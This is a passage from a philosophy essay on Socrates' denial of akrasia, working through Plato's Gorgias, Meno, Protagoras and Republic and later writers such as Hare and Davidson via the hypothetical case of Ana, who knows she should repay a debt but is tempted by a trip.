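Step 3 has a different problem, which is that "everyone wants what is good" can mean two things. Haslanger imagines baking a quiche with mushrooms she picked in the woods, not knowing that they are poisonous. The quiche will poison her, but she wants it as a good dinner. The claim could mean that people want what they *take* to be good, which is true of her. Barney calls this the Appearance thesis. It could also mean that people want only what *is* good, which Barney calls the Reality thesis. In that case she doesn't want the quiche, even if she says she does.

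Socrates relies on the Reality thesis in Plato's *Gorgias*, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925), when he argues with Polus, a teacher of rhetoric who envies tyrants because they can kill, banish and rob whomever they like. Socrates says that tyrants do what they think fit but may not do what they wish. A patient who swallows medicine wishes for health, not for the medicine, and a merchant who risks a voyage wishes for wealth. People do things that are neither good nor bad in themselves, such as walking or sailing, for the sake of something good. Likewise, a tyrant executes a rival because he thinks it will be better for himself, and he wishes to do it only if it is beneficial. If the execution is really worse for the tyrant, he has done what he thought fit but not what he wished. Polus has agreed that power is good, so he must admit that this tyrant doesn't have great power.

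Barney suspects an equivocation in the claim that the tyrant wishes to kill only if killing is beneficial. The cook would say, "If this is poisonous, I don't want it," meaning that she would stop wanting the quiche if she found out. Socrates needs her to mean that she doesn't want it now, because it is in fact poisonous. But then something other than wanting has to explain why she picks up her fork, and if that is "thinking fit", it would do everything that a desire does without being one.

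Two proposals accept that the person has the desire and still explain what has gone wrong. Chafets (2021), in *The Good and Its Guises*, suggests that every desire we act on includes a proviso: the cook wants to eat the quiche *provided that it is good*. The quiche makes her ill, so eating it doesn't satisfy that desire, even if she never learns the cause. Barney reads the Reality thesis as clarifying the Appearance thesis. On this reading, people who want something are trying to get what is really good, and they can fail, like a diner who reaches for the pepper and picks up the salt. The tyrant does want his rival dead, but he wants it as part of an attempt to get something good, and the attempt fails.

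Both repairs work for the cook and the tyrant, who go wrong because they believe something false, but not for Ana. She correctly believes that the trip will be good in some ways, so she gets what she wanted. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to choose the lesser of two real goods, and nothing Socrates says to Polus shows that she couldn't want the lesser one more.

### Does wrongdoing harm the wrongdoer?

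In both dialogues "bad" means bad for the person who wants it. Haslanger therefore separates the prudential paradox, that nobody knowingly pursues what is harmful to himself, from the moral paradox, that nobody knowingly does wrong. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, because wrongdoing often benefits the wrongdoer. If the cook knew about the mushrooms and served the quiche to a rich uncle, she would be doing wrong but might gain a great deal. To get from the prudential paradox to the moral one, Socrates has to add that acting unjustly is always worse for the agent than acting justly. Anyone who knew this and recognised an act as unjust would then be knowingly harming himself by doing it.

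Polus thinks the added premise is absurd and offers Archelaus as proof. Archelaus made himself ruler of Macedonia by getting his uncle and cousin drunk and having them murdered. He then threw his seven-year-old brother, the rightful heir, into a well and told the boy's mother that her son had fallen in while chasing a goose. Polus thinks Archelaus is happy and that most Athenians would gladly change places with him. Socrates replies that if Archelaus is unjust, he is wretched, and more wretched for having escaped punishment.

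Socrates builds his case on Polus's admission that doing wrong is "fouler", or more shameful, than suffering it, even though Polus thinks suffering it is worse. They agree that fair things are fair because they are pleasant or beneficial, and that foul things are foul because they are painful or harmful. So if doing wrong is fouler than suffering it, it must be more painful, more harmful, or both. Wrongdoers don't suffer more pain than their victims, so doing wrong must be more harmful. Polus then has to agree that nobody would choose what is both fouler and more harmful.

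Callicles says that Polus conceded too much because he was ashamed to say what he thought. He holds that only convention makes doing wrong more shameful than suffering it. The weak make the laws, he says, and they call it unjust to take more than one's share because they are afraid of the strong. He thinks suffering wrong is by nature both more shameful and worse. If he is right, Socrates loses the premise he started from, that doing wrong is more shameful.

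A critic can reject this argument without sharing Callicles' admiration for the strong. Gregory Vlastos argued in 1967 that the reasoning fails even if Polus's admission stands, because Socrates never settles who feels the pleasure or suffers the harm. When Socrates explains why bodies are beautiful, he mentions the delight of the person looking at them. By the same standard, a murder could be foul because it horrifies those who hear of it or harms the person who dies. Polus could then say that Archelaus's crimes were foul because they were terrible for the boy in the well, and that Archelaus himself came to no harm. This objection seems to me decisive against the argument, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

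Socrates also compares injustice to a disease, with the judge as its doctor. Wrongdoers who avoid punishment are like patients who fear the surgeon's knife more than the illness. Disease weakens or kills the body, but Socrates doesn't say here what an unjust soul is unable to do or enjoy. He argues that injustice is the most harmful condition because it is the foulest, so the same objection applies. In the *Republic*, Plato tries to explain the harm by arguing that injustice is a kind of civil war within the soul.

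If injustice always harms the unjust person most, Ana believes this, because she believes every truth. She could then take the trip only by knowingly harming herself, as the smoker seems to do every morning. If injustice doesn't always do this, Ana may be like the perfect measurer of her own pleasures and correctly judge that the trip is better for *her*. An argument about self-interest would then give her no reason to repay.

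### The guise of the good

The guise of the good, a modern descendant of the Appearance thesis, is the view that whatever a person wants, they want because it seems good to them in some way. In *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum (2013) distinguishes this view from motivational internalism. "Good" here doesn't mean morally good, so an amoralist who lives for money is not a counterexample if he sees something good in money.

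Supporters of the thesis often appeal to what we can understand. In her 1957 book *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose, and who can't mention anything desirable about it. She thought this made no sense. Tenenbaum replies that the oddness may come partly from the grammar, since a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs. Warren Quinn avoids that problem with the example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, but sees nothing good in doing so. Once we know about this disposition, we can predict what he will do when he enters a room, but we still don't see the point of turning on the radios.

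Michael Stocker attacked the thesis in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), calling the idea that only the good attracts people "clearly and simply false" (quoted in Boyle and Lavin 2009, *Goodness and Desire*). According to Barry (2009), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Psychology*, a counterexample requires someone who wants a thing while seeing nothing good in it. Wanting a thing she knows is bad isn't enough, because she may also see something good in it, as the smoker does. She needn't want it *because* it is bad, although that would be the most striking case.

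Augustine thought he had once wanted what is bad. As a boy he stole some pears, and he later wrote that he had "no motive for my wickedness except wickedness itself". *The Guise of the Bad in Augustines Pear* treats the story as a challenge to the principle, which Socrates defends in the *Meno*, that no one wants what is bad. But Augustine also says he wouldn't have stolen the pears alone, so he may have enjoyed the company or the daring.

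Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, gives a case that is harder to explain away. A man in despair smashes some crockery because doing so seems utterly worthless. He isn't trying to feel better, because he finds the attempt ludicrous. If smashing things seemed a good thing to do, even for someone in his condition, he would make a point of not doing it.

Velleman supports the example by comparing wanting with believing. Nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", because believing something is trying to get the truth right, and anyone who understands this sentence can see that it is false. If wanting were also an attempt to get right what is worth having, nobody could want something they thought was not worth having. But silly, spiteful and self-destructive people do seem to want such things. He concludes that desire aims only at what is attainable, so people can't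 want what they think is impossible or already the case, but they can want what they think is worthless.

Defenders of the thesis usually reply by looking for a hidden good. Anscombe suggested that Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil be thou my Good", sees good in his freedom from submission. Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan", who loves liberty and glory and rejects only what he thinks slavish. Similarly, a defender could say that the man in despair must see some good in expressing how he feels. Perhaps he does, but if the only evidence is that he smashed the plates, the defender is assuming what the example was supposed to test.

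Tenenbaum gives a better reply by not treating desires as beliefs. Gary Watson described a squash player who has just lost and has an urge to smash his opponent with his racket. The player doesn't believe this would be good, but it may *look* good to him, as the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. The same idea helps explain how small children can want things long before they have any concept of what is worth wanting, since a thing can appeal to a child as good without the child thinking "this is good."

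The thesis that people want only what looks good to them risks becoming trivial if "looks good" means no more than "attracts". Thomas Hobbes held that people call whatever they desire "good", and on his view the thesis is true but tells us nothing about desire. Barney answers for Plato that people want things because they find them good, and don't find them good merely because they want them. Finding a thing good must then be more than being drawn to it or finding it pleasant. Barry imagines a monk who thinks that sexual pleasure is the work of the devil. He knows that sex would be pleasant, denies that such pleasure is at all good, and wants it anyway. A defender of the thesis can say that it still looks good to him, but needs some evidence of this besides his desire. Gregory discusses a rival view, the "guise of reasons", on which people can desire to do only what they believe they have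 some reason to do. The monk is awkward for that view too, if he thinks that the pleasure gives him no reason at all.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, the guise of the good would do little to help Socrates. The version that best handles the counterexamples says that we desire what appears good to us, and the trip could still look better to Ana after she had judged it worse, like the drinker's bottle. To rule out akrasia, Socrates needs something closer to Davidson's principle that anyone who judges one option better than another also wants it more. Davidson admitted that it seems obvious that we may think x better, "yet want y more". He still thought the principle was true on a natural reading but, as Tenenbaum notes, said little about why.

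### Blame for ignorance

Many people reject the Socratic view because it seems to excuse everyone. Epoché Magazine's *On the Relation Between Virtue and Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of two people equally involved in an innocent person's death. One knew the morally relevant facts and the other was blamelessly ignorant of them. Ordinarily we would blame only the one who knew. But if all wrongdoing is ignorance, both acted in ignorance, and we can't blame either.

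In Plato's *Apology* (25c–26a), Socrates uses a similar thought to defend himself against Meletus, who has accused him of deliberately corrupting the young. Bad people harm those around them, Socrates says, so he would have to be very stupid to make his own companions worse on purpose. He concludes that either he doesn't corrupt them or he does it unwillingly. If he does it unwillingly, Meletus should have taken him aside and taught him better, because the courts are for people who need punishment, not instruction. The reply is clever, but if *all* wrongdoing is unwilling, it isn't clear who should be punished in court.

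In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that just punishment cures the soul, so a wrongdoer should hurry to the judge as he would to a doctor, and even accuse himself. On this view, a person might need punishment whether or not he deserved to suffer. Barney adds that Plato still holds the tyrant responsible, because the killings are his own acts even though he fails to get what he most deeply wants. On her reading, the tyrant deserves pity and re-education as well as punishment. But it is hard to see how flogging a thief would cure the ignorance that Socrates has in mind. It might teach him that stealing is risky, but he was supposed to be ignorant that stealing would harm him even if nobody ever caught him.

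Gideon Rosen, in "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004), built a general argument on the connection between ignorance and excuse. A less well-informed Ana might sincerely think that debts to friends don't count. Rosen holds that we can blame her for acting on this belief only if she is to blame for having it. She is to blame for having it only if she did something blameworthy earlier, such as refusing to listen when her friend complained. If she saw nothing wrong with refusing to listen, the same question arises about that refusal. The regress can end only at an act she did while judging that she shouldn't, which is clear-eyed akrasia.

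Rosen doesn't deny that such acts happen, but he thinks we can hardly ever be confident that one has, because clear-eyed akrasia is so hard to tell from a case in which the person's judgement gave way just before she acted. So we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame. If we add Socrates' denial of akrasia as a premise, it follows that nobody is ever to blame for anything. But the Ana who has all true beliefs has no ignorance to excuse her. If she can take the trip freely and against her better judgement, she is the kind of person Rosen would allow us to blame.

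Elizabeth Harman rejects Rosen's starting point in "Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?" (2011). She accepts that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse people. A cook who had good reason to think her mushrooms were safe isn't to blame for poisoning her guests. But Harman denies that ignorance of moral truths excuses anyone. She describes a man who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. He may have thought about it as carefully as most people think about their duties. Harman still blames him, even if he never knew better, because killing these people shows that he doesn't care enough about them. She thinks he can be to blame for the belief as well.

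Rosen's side can reply that if the man grew up in the family, never heard its code questioned, and reflected on it honestly, it may seem unfair to demand that he reach a conclusion nobody around him had reached. This worry has some force, and may be a reason to blame him less than we would blame an outsider who joined for the money. But it doesn't show that he is as innocent as the cook. She could be wrong about mushrooms and still care a great deal about her guests, whereas his mistake is about how much his victims matter.

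Harman's view would let Socrates say both that wrongdoers are ignorant and that we may blame them. But she blames the killer for caring too little about other people, and Socrates was trying to explain wrongdoing by ignorance alone. He could reply that caring too little about people is just failing to know what they are worth. He would then have to argue that nobody could know what a person is worth and still not care.

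## Why true belief may fail where knowledge would not

Socrates makes his boldest claims about knowledge, and Ana's beliefs could all be true without being knowledge. Near the end of the *Meno*, Plato has him ask whether the difference between knowledge and true belief affects what people do. Socrates answers that it doesn't while a true belief lasts, but that true beliefs tend not to last.

### The road to Larissa

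In Plato's *Meno* (1924), Socrates and Meno agree that good people are useful because they guide others well, and that nobody can do this without knowledge. Socrates then takes back the second point. He imagines one man who knows the road to the town of Larissa, and another who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Anyone who follows the second man will get there too. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way, and the man with an opinion only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man can't go wrong as long as his opinion is right. Meno then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than right opinion.

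Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move. A statue is worth a great deal if its owner has tied it down, but not much if it is loose, because it runs away. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, but they don't stay for long unless the person "makes them fast with causal reasoning" by working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and last. Socrates says he is only guessing about how this happens, though he counts the difference between knowledge and right opinion among the few things he would claim to know.

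Suppose Ana believes that she ought to repay a friend because her mother always told her to pay her debts. If someone tells her that nobody expects the money back so soon, she may have no answer, and she may drop the belief. She would have an answer if she had worked out that her friend promised to pay the rent because Ana had promised to repay the money. But a true belief can sometimes survive without reasons. Socrates goes on to say that Themistocles and other Athenian statesmen were guided by right opinion, as soothsayers are, and couldn't pass it on to others, yet their opinions evidently lasted long enough for them to govern.

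In the road example, Socrates also assumes that the man who thinks the left fork leads to Larissa will turn left, because he wants to get there and nothing on the other road attracts him. Socrates has shown that true belief can identify the right road as well as knowledge can, but not that people always act on their beliefs. Nor has he shown that having reasons for a belief protects it against anything except argument, and Ana's belief can fail when she opens the booking page even if nobody argues against it.

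### Changing one's mind at the last moment

The *Protagoras* explains how a person can lose a true belief without hearing an argument. Pleasures look larger when they are near, an effect Socrates calls the power of appearance. In Singpurwalla's translation (*Reasoning with the Irrational*, 2006), this power makes people "wander", exchange the same things "up and down", and regret what they chose. Someone with the art of measurement remains in the truth, much as the tied statues of the *Meno* stay in place.

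On Singpurwalla's account, a person at first correctly believes that A is better than B. As the pleasures of B come closer, she comes to think that B is better and does it. Afterwards she returns to her first opinion and regrets what she did. So Ana might judge at noon that she ought to repay, judge at nine in the evening that the trip is better, pay for it, and wake up appalled. She would not be akratic, because she did what she thought best at the time.

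*Socratic Appetites as Plotinian Reflectors* (Lightbody 2020) quotes an example from Terry Penner, a leading defender of this reading. Penner sees an oatmeal and raisin cookie and decides that it would be best not to have it. He still believes this as he starts across the room. When he is close enough to reach the cookie and see how delicious it looks, he changes his mind and eats it. As soon as it is in his mouth, he thinks he is a fool. Penner holds that when he reached for the cookie, he believed that eating it was best.

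On this account, no craving pushed him into eating the pastry. Everyone has a standing desire for whatever is best in the circumstances, and a belief about what is best turns it into a desire for a particular thing. If he believes that eating this pastry is best, his desire for the best becomes a desire to eat it. Anything that influences his conduct does so by changing his opinion. He goes wrong because he sees the same situation in one way and then in another, much as people see a drawing as a duck and then as a rabbit. A person with knowledge would keep one correct view while the others came and went.

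On Penner's reading, as on Wolfsdorf's, belief governs action just as firmly as knowledge does, but only knowledge can be relied on to last until the person acts.

Singpurwalla objects that giving in to temptation doesn't feel like changing one's mind. People are angry with a craving while they resist it, and ashamed while they give in. After an honest mistake they may say "I should have known better", but after giving in they say "I *did* know better". Penner could answer that the earlier judgement returns almost at once, along with the shame, and that switching quickly enough between the two judgements would feel like a struggle. Perhaps, but a change of mind that lasts half a second is very hard to tell from no change. His reading needs evidence of the change other than the lapse itself, which is one reason to look at experiments on how judgements shift as a temptation gets closer.

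In *Socratic Moral Psychology*, Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith agree with Penner that Socrates thinks people always do what they believe best at the time. But they argue that emotions and appetites can lead people into error by affecting what they believe. Lightbody reports some of their evidence. In the *Laches*, Socrates says that people can show courage in the face of pleasure and desire as well as pain and fear, which would be odd if these were only pieces of information. In the *Apology*, he describes questioning people reputed to be wise and exposing their ignorance. This hurt their pride and made them angry, and their anger made them want to slander him.

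Penner would say that the man in the kitchen wants the cookie because it has come to look best, and Brickhouse and Smith would add that it looks best partly because he is hungry for it. For Penner, the man needs a firmer intellectual grasp of his situation. In *Educating the appetites and passions* (2010), a chapter of their book, Brickhouse and Smith find Socrates also proposing ways to manage appetites, so moral education can't consist only of giving people correct beliefs. Christopher Rowe asks how different this Socrates is from the Plato of the later dialogues, who also wants to train people's desires. The resemblance is a problem for scholars who want to separate the two, but it doesn't make the psychology less plausible.

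Their account still faces the objection that a hunger strong enough to change the man's judgement might also move his hand without changing his judgement. Singpurwalla tries to answer this objection by asking whether a non-rational desire is a bare craving, an appearance that something is good, or a belief based on such an appearance. If it were a bare craving, it would be unclear why it must act through a person's beliefs, or why knowledge should quieten it. She argues that it is a kind of evaluation, which resists reasoning but isn't immune to it.

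If wanting the trip more involves *believing* that it is better, Ana can't want it more as long as she has no false beliefs. If the trip only *looks* better to her, as the bottle does to the drinker, she can be tempted while all her beliefs are true, and Socrates still has to explain why she never gives in.

Nearness also does not fully explain Ana's case. Her friend's relief would come tonight and the beach is a week away, so if distance were all that distorted her judgement, she should overrate the repayment. Storey, in *Mere Appearances*, argues that the power of appearance belongs only to bodily pleasures, such as food, drink and sex. On his reading of Socrates, the pleasures of acting well are greater but lack this obvious appeal. That would help explain why people rarely overestimate the pleasure of repaying a debt. But his examples are pleasures close at hand, so to cover Ana's case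 he would have to say that merely picturing warm water can have a similar effect.

### Theft, force and enchantment

In the *Republic*, Plato describes more ways of losing a true belief. Socrates is choosing rulers for an imaginary city and wants people who will hold on to the conviction that they must always do what they think best for the city. In Paul Shorey's translation (1930), Socrates says that people give up false beliefs willingly, when they learn better, but lose true ones only against their will. They lose a true belief by "theft" when they forget it or someone argues them out of it, by force when pain or grief makes them change their minds, and by enchantment when pleasure or fear does.

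Shorey's notes give an example of force. The philosopher Dionysius was a Stoic and held that pain is not an evil, until a disease of the eyes hurt him so much that he joined the Cyrenaics, who held that pleasure is the good. He must have known the Stoic arguments well, but they didn't keep him from changing his mind. One could reply that the Stoics were wrong about pain and that Dionysius had learned better. In that case he gave up a false belief, and Socrates would have to call the change voluntary. A person going through such a change can't always easily tell whether he has learned something from the experience or been bewitched by it.

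The reasoning that ties down the statues in the *Meno* would protect people well against theft, because someone who knows why a claim is true can answer an opponent and can work the claim out again after forgetting it. It is less obvious what reasoning could do against pain or pleasure, and Socrates doesn't rely on it here. He proposes to test the candidates from childhood with hardships, frights and pleasures, as trainers lead colts up to loud noises to see whether they shy, and to reject those who fail.

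Socrates develops the idea when he defines courage as a kind of preservation. The brave hold on to the conviction the law has given them about what is and isn't worth fearing, whether they feel pain, pleasure, desire or fear. He compares their education to dyeing. Dyers who want a lasting purple choose white wool and treat it carefully before they dip it, and then no washing will take the colour out. If they start with wool of another colour, or skip the treatment, the colour soon fades. In the comparison, the soldiers' training in music and gymnastics is the treatment, the laws are the dye, and pleasure is a detergent stronger than any used on cloth.

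In the *Meno*, a person secures a belief after acquiring it, by finding the reason for it. In the *Republic*, educators prepare the soldier beforehand, and he may never learn the reason at all. Socrates doesn't say that the soldier's correct belief is knowledge, and he calls the soldier's virtue only the courage "of a citizen", but the soldier still keeps his belief in battle. Socrates doesn't count an equally true belief as courage if someone has picked it up without this education, as an animal or a slave might.

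Wilburn, in *Akrasia and the Rule of Appetite in Plato's Protagoras and Republic*, notices that Socrates tests the future rulers only on whether they keep their beliefs. If Plato had thought that people often act against beliefs they still hold, Wilburn argues, he would have tested for that too. This is a good point, but the tests may be broader than Wilburn allows. Examiners can see only behavior, so a boy who runs away while thinking that he ought to stay would fail along with one who has changed his mind. Socrates also wants candidates who keep their composure throughout, which takes more than holding an opinion.

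### Leontius and the corpses

In the next part of the *Republic*, Socrates divides the soul. A thirsty person may refuse to drink, so something in him must urge him to drink and something else must hold him back. Socrates calls the first appetite and the second reason. He then adds spirit, the part that feels anger and pride, and tells the best-known story about temptation in Plato to show that spirit differs from appetite.

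As Plato tells it, Leontius was walking up from the Piraeus, the harbour of Athens, when he noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look at them but also felt dread and disgust. For a while he struggled and covered his eyes. Finally the desire overcame him. He forced his eyes open, ran up to the bodies, called his eyes wretches and told them to take their fill of the lovely sight.

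If Leontius still judges, as he runs, that he shouldn't look, this is clear-eyed akrasia, and Plato has abandoned what Socrates said in the *Protagoras*. Bobonich defends this traditional reading in *Agency in Plato's Republic*. Leontius calls his eyes *kakodaimones*, the opposite of the Greek word for "happy", and reason is the part of the soul that judges what makes for happiness. So reason seems to be condemning the act while it happens. Bobonich also relies on the story's place in the argument. Straight afterwards, Socrates says that spirit is reason's natural ally, and he then has to find a separate proof that the two are different. If Leontius's reason had come to approve of looking while his anger still objected, reason and spirit would already have disagreed, and Socrates would not have needed another proof.

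Wilburn replies that Socrates mentions only desire and anger in the story and never says that Leontius's reason had a view. In the examples where Socrates does mention reason, it wins. The thirsty man doesn't drink, and Odysseus, furious with the maidservants and suitors in his house, strikes his breast and waits. Wilburn adds that Plato would have needed only two parts of the soul to explain akrasia, so he must have had some other purpose in dividing it into three.

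He thinks that Plato's real subject is which part of the soul rules. Appetite rules by corrupting what people believe. In a later book, Socrates describes a man who puts his love of money on a throne, with reason sitting at its feet as a slave that may think only about how to get richer. This man has come to believe that wealth is the greatest good, so he doesn't pursue it against his better judgement. Another character lacks learning and true principles, and false and boastful opinions take their place. Both men are ignorant in the way Socrates always said wrongdoers were, but their unruly desires caused that ignorance.

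Wilburn's examples show what interests Plato most, but they don't show that he thought akrasia impossible. Just after the story of Leontius, Socrates remarks that people often reproach themselves when desires force them to act "contrary to calculation". Wilburn grants that, on the surface, this describes people acting against their better judgement, and it is hard to see what else it could describe. Bobonich accepts that in the *Republic* appetite and spirit influence reason mainly by changing its beliefs, but he adds that in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from about the same time, Plato compares appetite to a black horse that drags an unwilling charioteer towards a beautiful boy. Plato probably did come to accept clear-eyed akrasia, while worrying much more about how people lose their true beliefs.

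Whether Leontius acted freely is less clear. Bobonich thinks that, for Plato, people probably always act on their strongest desire, which needn't be their desire for what is best. He admits that, on this view, a person may seem to be under compulsion, or at least to make no choice that settles what he does. If Leontius couldn't have walked on, he wasn't akratic, whatever he thought about looking at the corpses.

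The divided soul also makes it harder to say what Ana believes. Storey points to a passage late in the *Republic* in which someone looks at an optical illusion. Reason calculates that the appearance is false, but another part of the soul, which can't calculate, believes the appearance. Storey argues that appetite and spirit judge everything by how it looks. If so, Ana's reason could believe that she ought to repay while her appetite believed that the trip was better. If we count the appetite's belief as a false belief of Ana's, a person with only true beliefs would need appetites that were never taken in by appearances, and such a person would already have a good part of what Plato means by virtue. It seems more natural to say that the trip attracts Ana and that she isn't fooled.

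### What would keep Ana's belief in place

"Ana has all true beliefs" might mean that she has them at noon, or that she has them at every moment until she spends the money. If she has them only at noon, she can easily lose one and do wrong at nine that evening, and Socrates can still say that she acted in ignorance. If she has them throughout, she can't change her mind. To take the trip, she would have to be akratic or indifferent, or have the right belief without using it, like the drunk in Aristotle's example. Although nobody has all true beliefs, the first case also applies to ordinary people, who can lose a true belief before they act on it.

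More information wouldn't help Ana, because at noon she already believes every truth that bears on the debt, including the reasons for repaying it and the fact that the trip will look better tonight than it is. She could lack only a grasp of how the reasons support the conclusion, which knowledge requires in the *Meno*. Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, argues that knowledge in the *Republic* measures the truth of a person's opinions. With such knowledge, Ana could check the thought that the trip is better against her reasons and reject it. But she would have to do this with the booking page open, when she least wants to, and Penner's case shows that someone can have reasons for leaving a cookie alone a few seconds before eating it.

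One could insist, in line with the ideal of knowledge Pasnau finds in the *Protagoras*, that a person who doesn't check never had knowledge, but that leaves open what Ana would have to do, or be like, to have it.

If she expects to see things differently by evening, she can allow for that by sending the money at noon. She would then do the right thing even if her belief later gave way. This works only for actions that can be done in advance, so it wouldn't help a soldier who has to fight tomorrow.

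The trained character described in the *Republic* seems the better protection against pleasure and fear. Many people who never miss a repayment would struggle to say why promises bind them. But soldiers trained under bad laws would hold their false convictions just as stubbornly, and would be harder to argue with. Plato's soldiers have correct beliefs only because the lawgiver chose those beliefs well. So someone has to know what is worth believing, even if character preserves the belief under pressure.

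A follower of Socrates can accept all this. If virtue keeps the true belief in place and the belief guides the action, people still do wrong only in ignorance. Virtue has a second task only if people can act against a belief they still hold. Bobonich says that once Plato allows for this, preventing it becomes a main task of the virtues other than wisdom. Leontius could have kept every conviction the law had given him and still have needed something to stop him running towards the corpses.

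## Whether people act against a judgement they still hold

In the *Protagoras*, Socrates concluded that nobody does what Leontius seems to do. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion in the twentieth century. He started from what it is to think that one ought to do something, and did not rely on pleasure or on any theory of what people want. Most philosophers since have thought him wrong but have found it hard to explain how someone can freely act against a judgement she still holds.

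### A command to oneself

Hare set out his view in *The Language of Morals* (1952) and *Freedom and Reason* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, which in Ana's case goes like this:

1. The function of a judgement like "I ought to repay" is to guide conduct.
2. To do that, it must logically imply an answer when Ana asks herself, "What shall I do?"
3. No description of the facts answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me repay."
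4. So "I ought to repay" entails "Let me repay."
5. Someone who sincerely accepts a judgement also accepts what it entails. If Ana sincerely thinks she ought to repay, she accepts the command.
6. To accept a command addressed to oneself is to obey it, if the time for obeying has come and one is physically and psychologically able.
7. So if Ana can repay now and doesn't, she doesn't sincerely think that she ought to.

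Hare holds that, by definition, people do what they think they ought to do whenever they can. He therefore has to redescribe every apparent exception in one of two ways. Some people are unable to do what they think they ought to do, such as Medea, the sorceress of Greek myth, whose passions, he says, leave her literally powerless. Others use "ought" in what Hare calls an inverted-commas sense. When such a person says "I know I ought to repay", he is only reporting that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say so, and isn't making that judgement himself.

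Hare's colleague J. L. Austin described a college dinner where an ice-cream bombe is served, cut into one segment for each person. Austin is tempted and takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote. The example is a convincing objection to the idea that temptation always takes away self-control. But it doesn't rule out Hare's other explanation, because a man so calm about a second helping may not really think he ought to leave it. A counterexample to Hare needs someone who stays in control and sincerely believes he ought to act otherwise.

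Step 6 is the weakest part of the argument because people can accept a command and then fail to carry it out, though Hare calls the step a tautology. Mele (2005), in *Weakness of the Will*, examines a version of the argument that puts an intention between judgement and action. In this version, anyone who judges an act best intends to do it, and anyone who intends to do something now and doesn't do it was unable to. The second claim is false, because a baseball pitcher can intend to throw a strike and miss even though he was able to throw one. People who compulsively wash their hands while believing it would be best not to are a problem for the first claim. They intend to wash, so if judging were enough for intending, they would also have to intend not to wash. It is more plausible that they judge it best not to wash without intending not to. If that can happen to them, Hare would need a further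 argument to show that it can't happen to someone who is free.

Hare argued that the alternative to his view was worse. If "ought" had no built-in connection with action, not doing what you think best would be no odder than noticing the roundest stone nearby and picking up a different one. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, agrees that this would be hard to accept, since working out what is best would then be no more closely connected to what we do than working out what is *chic*, and would matter only to people who happened to care about it. Most later writers have therefore looked for a connection between judgement and action that is real but can fail.

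On Hare's view, Ana repays the money if she sincerely thinks she ought to and is able to. This supports Socrates less than it seems to, because Hare sharply separates "ought" judgements from descriptions. Ana could accept every true description of her situation, including the fact that everyone she respects would tell her to repay, without judging that she ought to. If we count that judgement among her true beliefs, she is certain to act on it only because Hare doesn't count anyone as holding it unless they act on it. Pasnau found the same feature in Socrates' ideal of knowledge.

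### Davidson's two judgements

Davidson thought it "absolutely certain" that akrasia happens, and he wanted to know why it can seem impossible. He traced the difficulty to two principles:

- **P1.** If someone wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*, and believes she is free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she does either of them intentionally.
- **P2.** If someone judges that it would be better to do *a* than to do *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than she wants to do *b*.

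Ana judges that repaying the friend would be better than taking the trip, so by P2 she wants to repay the friend more than she wants to take the trip. She believes that she could do either, so by P1 she won't intentionally take the trip. *What is missing from analytic-inspired contemporary discussions of akrasia* (Campos 2025) lists three responses. Hare denied that there are any akratic actions. Mele rejects P2. Davidson kept both principles and argued that, properly understood, they don't rule akrasia out.

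Davidson's solution distinguishes judgements about what is better in light of certain reasons from unconditional judgements about what is better. When Ana starts thinking about the money, she makes judgements of the first kind, such as "In light of my friend's rent, repaying is better" and "In light of how tired I am, the trip is better." Both can be true, so neither can commit her to an unconditional conclusion. She then judges that, in light of everything relevant, repaying is better. Davidson points out that this judgement has the same form as the first two. It describes how a body of reasons bears on two options, and it doesn't logically entail the unconditional judgement "Repaying is better."

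The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to Hercule Poirot, who might think that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is the murderer. For Davidson, the "better judgement" an akratic person acts against is similarly one that takes all her reasons into account. P1 and P2 concern unconditional judgements, and she has never reached the unconditional judgement that would have made her do the better thing. Tappolet adds that, on Davidson's account, she goes on to judge unconditionally that the *worse* option is better.

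Such a person doesn't contradict herself, but Davidson thinks she is irrational. She violates his principle of continence, that we should do what we judge best on the basis of all the relevant reasons available to us. She has some reason for taking the trip, for instance that it will be fun, but in her own view no good reason for taking it *rather than* repaying. Davidson says she finds something "essentially surd" in her own behaviour, meaning she can't make sense of it.

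Although Davidson set out to defend the possibility of akrasia, his principles support Socrates about the Ana who has all true beliefs. If repaying is better, she believes that it is, so she has made the unconditional judgement, and by P1 and P2 she repays. She could take the trip only if she lacked that true belief or had replaced it with the false belief that the trip is better. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that an unconditional judgement is really an intention, which she might lack whatever she believed. But as Henden (2004) presents Davidson's view in *Intentions, All-Out Evaluations and Weakness of the Will*, an intention is a judgement that one act is better than another, and such a judgement can be true or false.

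### Sam and the divorce lawyer

In 1979 Bratman described a man called Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend tells him that his reasons for stopping are plainly stronger, and asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid and doesn't think it best: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

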